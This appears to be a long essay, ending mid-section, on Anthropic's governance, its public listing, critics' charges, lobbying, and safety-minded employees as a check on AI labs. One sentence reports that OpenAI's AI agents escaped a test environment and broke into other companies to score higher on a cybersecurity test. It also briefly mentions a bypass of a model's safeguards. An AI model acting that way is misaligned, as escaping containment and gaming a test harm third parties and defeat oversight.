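The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the mission, and its power has no expiry date. Four people currently fill its five seats:

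- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

None of the trustees made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not a safety body. Trustees who choose directors may need good judgement of people more than technical knowledge, but they will depend on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

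*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the criticism that the trust and the board are weak, opaque and influenced by investors. Part of that criticism looks out of date given the filing, because Amazon and Google have no votes and public shareholders can always be outvoted. Elliott Management helped force a change of strategy at BP, but no activist fund could do that at Anthropic. The trust can also elect directors itself, whereas Ben & Jerry's independent directors needed Unilever to elect the people they chose.

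The criticism that the trust is weak is harder to dismiss. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. The trust will have the most influence once enough founders have left, so for now the mission depends largely on the judgement of the seven founders. If they decide that racing is responsible, neither the trustees nor the public can easily stop them.

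### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the initial public offering raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its value rose to about $1.76 trillion by the end of the first day, then fell closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month.

Outside investors may have few votes, but Anthropic still needs their money and its customers' money. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is almost 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion. The company expects its revenue to rise well above that rate, and it had $131 billion in hand before the listing. It could probably afford a short pause in development, but a long one would make the commitments very hard to meet, although Anthropic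 promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

On the morning of the listing, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told an audience at the exchange that the company's "safety-first" culture set it apart from other technology companies. Outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, more than 100 protesters, including the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

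### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* had appeared the day before. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes it as having "joined a rare coalition", but a week later the center wrote in its newsletter that it had led the effort. By then more than 1,000 people had signed the statement.

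Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, noted that the statement's signatories rarely agree about AI. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The economist Oliver Hart, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories were united by concern about a company that had come to believe it served "the greater good" by dominating.

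The range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. But a Fields Medal does not qualify someone to judge a safety policy, and some signatories have their own interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. The signatures are weak evidence that the charges are true, and each charge has to be judged on the evidence for it.

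According to the signatories, Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI before anyone else, while warning that people could lose control of it and that it could put too much power in a few hands. These facts are largely undisputed. In its share documents, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz read the same documents as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, and found a claim in them that the company would lose to its competitors without it.

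Anthropic answers that it is making a calculated bet. A person can think a technology dangerous and still build it to keep less careful people from getting there first, so doing both does not by itself prove hypocrisy. The charge is more damaging if, as Soares argues, Anthropic is not doing much to slow the race. Soares also accused Dario Amodei of being evasive. In September 2026 the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and according to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation.

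Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, went further, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is one person's report of other people's opinions. It also doesn't imply that Anthropic is the most careless company, because whichever lab is furthest ahead will face the dangers first, however careful it is.

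The second charge is that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It clearly does, as Daniela Amodei's speech at the Nasdaq showed. A company does nothing wrong by advertising a quality it has, so this charge adds little unless the reputation is undeserved.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic used its share documents to seek credit for a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He found that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company that used safety mainly to win over investors might be expected to emphasize both. But if Anthropic stresses danger when addressing researchers and lawmakers, and normality when addressing shareholders, each group could be misled.

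The best evidence for the charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The rewrite did weaken them, but Anthropic announced and explained the change, so "quietly" describes it poorly and fits some of the smaller revisions in 2025 better.

### The lobbying record

The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". When the Center for AI Safety published the statement, it claimed more narrowly that the company had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Two episodes partly support this narrower claim.

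The first concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing for the most expensive AI models and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Anthropic opposed the bill as first written and asked for changes, in particular that the state punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand. Legislators accepted some of the changes. On 21 August, Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, as THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

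Lansing did not mention the letter and said Anthropic had publicly opposed the bill. The company's defenders say it was trying to weaken a strong bill that could not otherwise pass. This is hard to test because even the weaker version was vetoed. In *Poll*, which the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) commissioned during the debate, 65% of Californian voters supported the bill as written and 25% opposed it. The institute was campaigning against Anthropic's changes, and most voters had probably not read the bill, so the poll is better evidence that voters wanted regulation than that they preferred a particular draft.

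Anthropic did endorse SB 53, the law that California passed the following year. According to a California Senate press release, SB 53 turned the leading developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties. The law therefore required little new of Anthropic, and it bound its competitors too. This makes the endorsement weak evidence of commitment, though it may have been sincere. But much of Silicon Valley fought the new laws in California and New York, and Anthropic has since asked states for stricter ones, arguing that developers' own reports are no longer enough.

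The second episode began on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
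- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Outside evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
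- The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that Anthropic's version made dangerous models much harder to block and set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described Anthropic as a company long seen as promoting safety but now on the defensive.

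Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal government work, said that congressional offices had asked to see its published proposals as a bill. He added that the text left out some things the company wanted, such as the ideas in Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, which were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded. He argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill shows Congress what it would accept, and that he would now reject such a compromise even if its terms were good.

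On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (Mercer, 2026) reports him saying that his staff had gone further than he intended, that the language overriding state laws was too broad, and that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. His account makes it somewhat less likely that he, at least, deliberately planned to weaken the law. It also means that the industry's most prominent advocate of AI regulation let a draft law go to Congress in his company's name without reading it.

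The charge that the regulation is "self-serving" combines two opposing complaints. Safety campaigners say that Anthropic's proposals are too weak and would protect it from the government. Supporters of open models, which anyone can download and modify, worry that the rules would be too strict for everyone except Anthropic and other rich companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller firms more. Both complaints could be right about different provisions. But evidence that Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act does not support the complaint that the company wants heavy rules to shut out competitors.

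### What Anthropic's principles have cost it

Anthropic replies to its critics that it is running a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and to make safety something AI companies compete on. The policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted after the first Responsible Scaling Policy are some evidence for this.

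Competitors can also copy a company that loosens its safety commitments. After the February rewrite, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives every lab more reason to loosen its commitments. Under Anthropic's theory of a race to the top, the winner is supposed to profit, so the company's commercial success is consistent with the theory. But that success cannot show that Anthropic would put safety first when safety and commercial success conflict.

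Amodei's calls for binding rules and a slower pace have also done the company little direct harm. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his latest proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. The rules he wants would apply to every frontier developer, so Anthropic would not fall behind by obeying them, and a slowdown could help whichever company was ahead. Mowshowitz found in the share documents that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors did, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

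Giving outside evaluators access has a modest but real downside for Anthropic. The evaluation group METR has used its access to the company's internal information to criticise Anthropic's risk reports in public. Amodei's campaign may also have made political enemies, though its effects are hard to separate from those of Anthropic's other disputes with the government.

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice in February 2026. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on tighter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which discourages military contractors from using its products.

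Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million. That is not much for a company that took in about $180 million a day by the third quarter, though it was earning far less in February. The designation was the greater threat because it could also drive away other customers. An uncommitted company would probably have accepted the department's terms, since it could have kept the contract without most of its customers noticing, so Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal of commitment.

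But the refusal concerned surveillance and weapons. It shows that Anthropic's leaders will risk money and official favour for some of their principles, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would delay a model while a competitor caught up. Thompson was more critical, concluding from the dispute that Anthropic believes it should have the final say over how people use its technology. Someone who shares the company's worries about autonomous weapons may admire the refusal and still be uneasy about a private company overruling an elected government.

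### Safety as a commercial strength

Some critics think Anthropic's warnings are advertising. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is very powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, largely because it could attack computer systems. Two months later Anthropic publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards.

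Thompson sympathised with the cynics but accepted that the cautious release could have been justified. Anthropic also lost sales during the months of delay, and the government took the danger seriously. Soon after Fable's release, officials ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users because they believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. To comply, the company had to disable the model for everybody.

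Anthropic then argued that the officials had overreacted. It said the technique had uncovered only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Thompson asked why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. One possible answer is that Anthropic can consider a model dangerous in general but this weakness trivial. Even so, after warning of the danger while it controlled the release, the company played it down when the government intervened.

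Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a different version of the marketing charge. The institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes her as saying that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself because that veneer no longer served the company's interests. She thought Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots cause now, including through ordinary errors. Her reading explains why Anthropic would loosen a policy in February 2026, but not why it risked its business with the military that same month.

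Thompson called it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that Anthropic's safety policies so often help its business. He thinks the company's safety arguments work commercially because its leaders sincerely believe them. Researchers can build an extraordinarily powerful technology while seeing themselves as careful enough to handle it. OpenAI, by contrast, spent years divided between its research and its sudden consumer success, and lost many of its staff to Anthropic.

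One of his examples was Anthropic's release of Fable. The company announced that the model would perform worse for customers who were using it to develop frontier language models, and that they would not be told when this happened. Anthropic said it did not want to help developers who might lack its safeguards, and estimated that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later reversed the policy, and Fable now passes such requests to a weaker model and tells the customer. The original policy would have slowed down competitors and could also have reduced risk, so the company's motives can't be inferred from it. The secrecy is harder to defend, because customers would have paid for a model without knowing that its performance had been reduced.

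Anthropic also began keeping all Fable usage data for 30 days, including data from business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to catch people getting around the safeguards and would not train models on it. Thompson suspected it eventually would, because usage data is so valuable for improving the next model.

If the policy was a commercial move, it has not worked well so far. Mowshowitz listed Fable's data retention among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, along with the poor reception of some of its other models, and noted that the company discusses the problem in its share documents. Anthropic may still profit from the data later, but for now the rule is one of the few safety measures that seem to have driven away ordinary paying customers.

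## Safety-minded employees as recruits and as a check

A lab's reputation for safety matters to recruits as well as to customers, because its best researchers could easily join a competitor. People who join for the mission may turn down more money elsewhere. They are also well placed to notice when the lab departs from it, and to object.

### What a good cause is worth to an employer

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people would accept lower pay at a company that does good. The job may feel more meaningful. People may also expect a company that is generous to strangers to treat its staff fairly, which would appeal even to someone entirely selfish.

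*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments on workers who did not know they were taking part in research. In the first, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. She asked 434 workers for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job. A payment was then chosen at random, and anyone who had asked for more did not get the job, so workers had good reason to answer honestly.

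Most of the workers had first read that the company gave to charity. They asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents among those who had not. The 11% difference was only marginally significant, so it could be due to chance. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings, who normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers but gave up about 6 cents of that after reading about the charity.

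In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on the freelancing website Elance. Some of the 79 bidders read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73, 44% less than the others' average of $131. A few very high bids exaggerated the gap, which fell from $57 to about $30 when Burbano removed extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the bidders. That was still a large gap, given that the start-up had only stated an intention.

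Burbano also asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they had understood the message about charity. Those who took it as a sign that the company treated its workers well asked for nearly 4 cents less than those who did not. Feeling good about the work because of the message seemed to matter less. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an ethical reputation also attracts people who just want a decent employer.

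A good cause may attract better workers too. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They randomly varied the pay they offered more than 1,100 job seekers and whether they described the company's social purpose. Describing the purpose increased applications by about 25%, while raising pay from $11 to $15 an hour increased them by 32%.

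The people who applied after hearing about the social purpose worked faster and more accurately. Hedblom and colleagues estimated that their output cost about 25% less per unit. The researchers also reminded some employees of the company's good works during the job. These employees worked faster and took fewer breaks, with no sign of lower quality.

John List, one of the three researchers, also found that CSR can make workers behave worse. In a separate experiment, reported in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 3,000 people and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the company introduced CSR. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. Both results could be true, since a good cause may attract better workers and still give some of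 them an excuse to shirk.

These were short, simple jobs, and the good cause was separate from the work, whereas at a mission-founded lab the work is supposed to carry out the mission. Nobody appears to have tested whether moral licensing still occurs there, but it might, for example if researchers who spend all day on safety feel less need to question what their employer does with the results.

### Recruiting for a mission on a high salary

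Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers in late 2026, according to Fore in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Its mission therefore probably does less to lower wages than to help people choose between several employers that pay well.

The little data available on staff turnover suggests that Anthropic has an advantage. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic's mission could explain this, but so could the rapid rise in the value of its shares.

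Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that so much money makes it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. Anthropic has asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate reported answering, "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0."

Recruits learn from the question that such a decision is possible, which might make it harder for them to complain if it is ever made. The question is a weak test of commitment, because candidates lose nothing by giving the answer they think the company wants. Fore reports that some candidates pay more than $4,000 for coaching before their interviews.

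The company is also hiring for different work. In autumn 2026, about 120 of its more than 600 open jobs were in sales and just over 60 were in AI research and engineering. A salesperson can care about safety as much as a researcher does, but is less likely to have joined because of it or to know how a safety test went.

### OpenAI's staff against its board

Employees used their power most dramatically in November 2023, when they defended a chief executive. On 17 November OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed.

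Altman returned on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The staff saw this as a reason for the directors to leave, though a nonprofit's directors could reasonably take that view, since their duty was to the mission rather than to the company.

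Money may have influenced the staff who threatened to leave OpenAI. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer also meant that staff risked unusually little by threatening to leave, because they could expect to keep doing similar work with the same colleagues.

But the staff also had little reason to trust the board's decision. The directors accused Altman of dishonesty but gave no examples, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a claim they could not check. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of worries about product safety. Some of the directors' evidence became public only at the Musk trial in 2026. If the directors had shared it in 2023, fewer people might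 have signed.

The episode showed that a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive but still need the staff to accept its decision. Employees who can restore a chief executive could presumably also refuse to work for one who abandoned safety, but they would need to agree that the executive had abandoned it.

### Shares in return for silence

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

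Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, which are shares an employee has worked long enough to own. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. An executive may sign papers without reading every clause, so the signature does not prove he was lying. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would remove the clause.

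These terms made it hard to tell why few former employees criticised OpenAI. An outsider could have concluded that they had few complaints, when some were keeping quiet to protect their savings. A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce those promises against anyone who raised safety concerns.

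In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI. It said that companies such as OpenAI stifle criticism and oversight, as The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported. The signatories asked companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
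- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts
- support a culture in which staff can criticise the company openly
- not punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, and give less help to a researcher who thinks a legal product is dangerous. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who raise such concerns, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer who comes across a problem while working on something else may have less protection.

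### Two resignations and a protest in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in danger from several connected crises, and that it was hard to let one's values govern one's actions, including at Anthropic. He did not accuse the company of a particular failure. Anthropic dropped most of its commitment to pause about two weeks later, but nothing in the letter shows that he left for this reason.

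The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The New York Times. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, arguing that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that a company selling advertisements would be tempted to exploit this. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which had also made early promises about privacy. Outsiders could follow up her warning more easily than Sharma's, because they could watch what OpenAI did with its advertisements.

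Employees also put pressure on their companies without leaving. During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they urged their leaders to refuse to let AI be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight.

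This letter asked employers to join in a refusal that could lose them government business. Soon afterwards, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. The protest may have encouraged OpenAI to ask for those limits, but it did not produce the joint refusal that the signatories wanted.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger group of employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

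SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that a letter received 1,134 signatures on its first day. It had more than 1,300 by September. The letter warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and said that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways of pacing automated AI development.

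Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduced a rough count of who had signed the letter by that evening, with each company's staff size estimated from LinkedIn profiles.

| Company | Signatories | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind, including some other Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

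The figures suggest that concern about the pace of AI is more common at Anthropic, or that its staff find it easier to express. But nine-tenths of its employees had not signed. Some may have disagreed, while others may have been away, disliked open letters or worked in jobs where nobody asked them to sign. Mowshowitz noted that senior researchers were more likely to sign than employees overall.

Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Employees could therefore sign without opposing their managers, which helps explain why so many did. For the same reason, the letter put little pressure on those managers.

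Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible later. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one, and doing so did not conflict with anything in the letter.

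Nate Soares thought the letter's wording was too soft. Its opening sentence says that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". He objected that experts argue about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is closer to 2% or 90%, and wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought a blunter one would have attracted fewer people and fewer senior ones.

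The letter was valuable mainly as testimony. A chief executive who warns about AI may be trying to impress investors or shape regulation. A warning signed by more than a thousand employees of competing companies is harder to dismiss as one company's marketing, although most of them also have a financial stake in the industry's success.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

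Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no competitor would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the researcher thought the safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not say it was fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI. He wanted a coordinated slowdown and suggested that it might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

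Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* reported. Giving them up is evidence that he was sincere. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited until November, kept the shares and resigned when the company went public. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which answers the suspicion that people talk about extinction to advertise powerful products. He still owned shares in OpenAI but criticised it just as publicly.

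He had less evidence about Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. He said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what would happen next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that Anthropic had broken any particular promise.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown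 AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

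Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then largely agreed too. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." At the same time, Amodei published a plan under which Anthropic would continue to build AI.

These replies gave the public information it could not easily have got elsewhere. The head of the relevant research is in a position to say that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, and an outsider who reads the company's risk reports is not. It also reflects well on Anthropic that two employees could write this under their own names and apparently keep their jobs.

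But the agreement also made the criticism easier for Anthropic to withstand. A company that denies a charge has to defend its denial, and journalists can look for evidence that the denial is false. Anthropic accepted most of what Coxon said about the danger and disagreed mainly about whether to keep competing. The argument then moved from what Anthropic was doing to what its competitors might do, which is much harder to check.

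### When staff restrain a company and when they protect it

Managers have the most to fear from employees who are hard to replace and can leave together. OpenAI's staff were in that position in 2023, when Microsoft was ready to hire them all. Safety-minded employees usually leave one at a time, without such an offer. OpenAI's dissenters could at least go to Anthropic, which deprived OpenAI of good researchers and strengthened a competitor. An Anthropic employee who thinks no lab is careful enough has no similar place to go. Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

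Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth about $232 billion at the listing price, an average of $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders' stakes of about $139 billion, everyone else averaged about $17.5 million. At least 400 early employees had $100 million or more, so most employees had much less than the average.

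Employees who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. An employee who sells the maximum will still hold 55%. A long pause could sharply reduce the value of those shares, so nearly everyone who might call for one would lose money from it.

Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone who has sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign, while someone with a mortgage and unvested shares may not be able to. Kokotajlo and Coxon both expected to give up a lot by leaving, and many of their colleagues may have stayed to avoid the same loss. If so, more employees may speak out once they have sold their shares. But people who have grown rich at a company may also find it harder to believe that it is doing harm.

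Growth can weaken employees' ability to act as a check. When Anthropic was small, a manager who ignored the mission would have faced an office full of people who had joined for it. In a company of more than 5,000, those people can be a minority even if none of them has left. They may also know less about what is happening, and employees can hardly object to risks they haven't read about. The 200 employees who must now see Anthropic's full risk reports are under 4% of the company.

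There is a reasonable case for the restriction, because secrets leak more easily from 5,000 people than from 200. The people with access could also be best able to judge the reports. Much depends on who chooses these people and whether they include known sceptics.

When employees who are worried about safety resign, those who remain are on average less worried. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, just when it most needs their complaints. When much of OpenAI's superalignment team left in 2024, the company lost many of the people who would have asked why the team had not received the computing power it was promised.

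A resignation can still do some good if the person is free to explain it, because the public then learns about the argument inside the company, as it did when Coxon resigned. OpenAI's non-disparagement terms mattered because they allowed the company to lose its critics without the public hearing from them.

Many safety-minded employees think that someone less careful would take their job if they left, and that a less careful company would take the lead if theirs stopped. Either belief may be true. A safety researcher who stays can influence colleagues, learn what the company is planning and warn others if it becomes reckless, most of which an outsider can't do.

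Every researcher can make this argument, just as every lab can make the case against pausing alone. Each researcher may be right that leaving would change nothing, even though the work they fear could not continue if they all left. The argument also gives people no point at which to stop, because there is nearly always someone less careful to worry about. Coxon said the mood at the labs "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that such fears can help people justify pushing ahead.

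Managers have little reason to worry about employees who will stay whatever happens. Employees have more influence if they decide in advance what they would not accept and tell their managers. Several hundred researchers could do this together, for example by saying they would stop work if the company trained a model without the safeguards it had promised. That would ask far more of a lab than "Pacing the Frontier" did. Signatories would also risk a real loss, so fewer people would probably sign.

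## Telling safety-washing from drift, compromise and disagreement

An employee deciding whether to protest needs some idea why a lab's conduct no longer matches its promises. A lab that never meant to keep a promise deserves a different response from one that gave it up to save something more important. Management researchers have tried to tell such cases apart in organisations that are easier to measure than AI labs.

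### Loan size as a measure of drift

Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011) pointed out in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* that a microfinance lender can make larger loans and still be true to its mission. Researchers often treat a rise in a lender's average loan as a sign of mission drift, because poor borrowers usually want small loans. But the lender may be raising the limit for clients who have repaid earlier loans, or lending to better-off people to pay for serving more poor ones, which economists call cross-subsidy. Armendáriz and Szafarz counted larger loans as drift only if wealthier clients crowd out the poor, and thought there was a "thin line" between drift and cross-subsidy.

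BRAC, a large Asian lender whose stated mission was to reduce poverty, had an average loan of $188 in 2007. Spandana, another large Asian lender, aimed to be a leading provider of financial services and had an average loan of $199. The $11 difference is very little evidence of which lender was serving the poor.

Cross-subsidy resembles strategic compromise, and AI labs make a similar defense when they say that selling powerful models pays for safety research. A critic who sees only rising sales can't tell whether the sales support the mission or have replaced it. The critic would also need to know how the safety research was doing, just as a microfinance researcher would need to count the poor borrowers.

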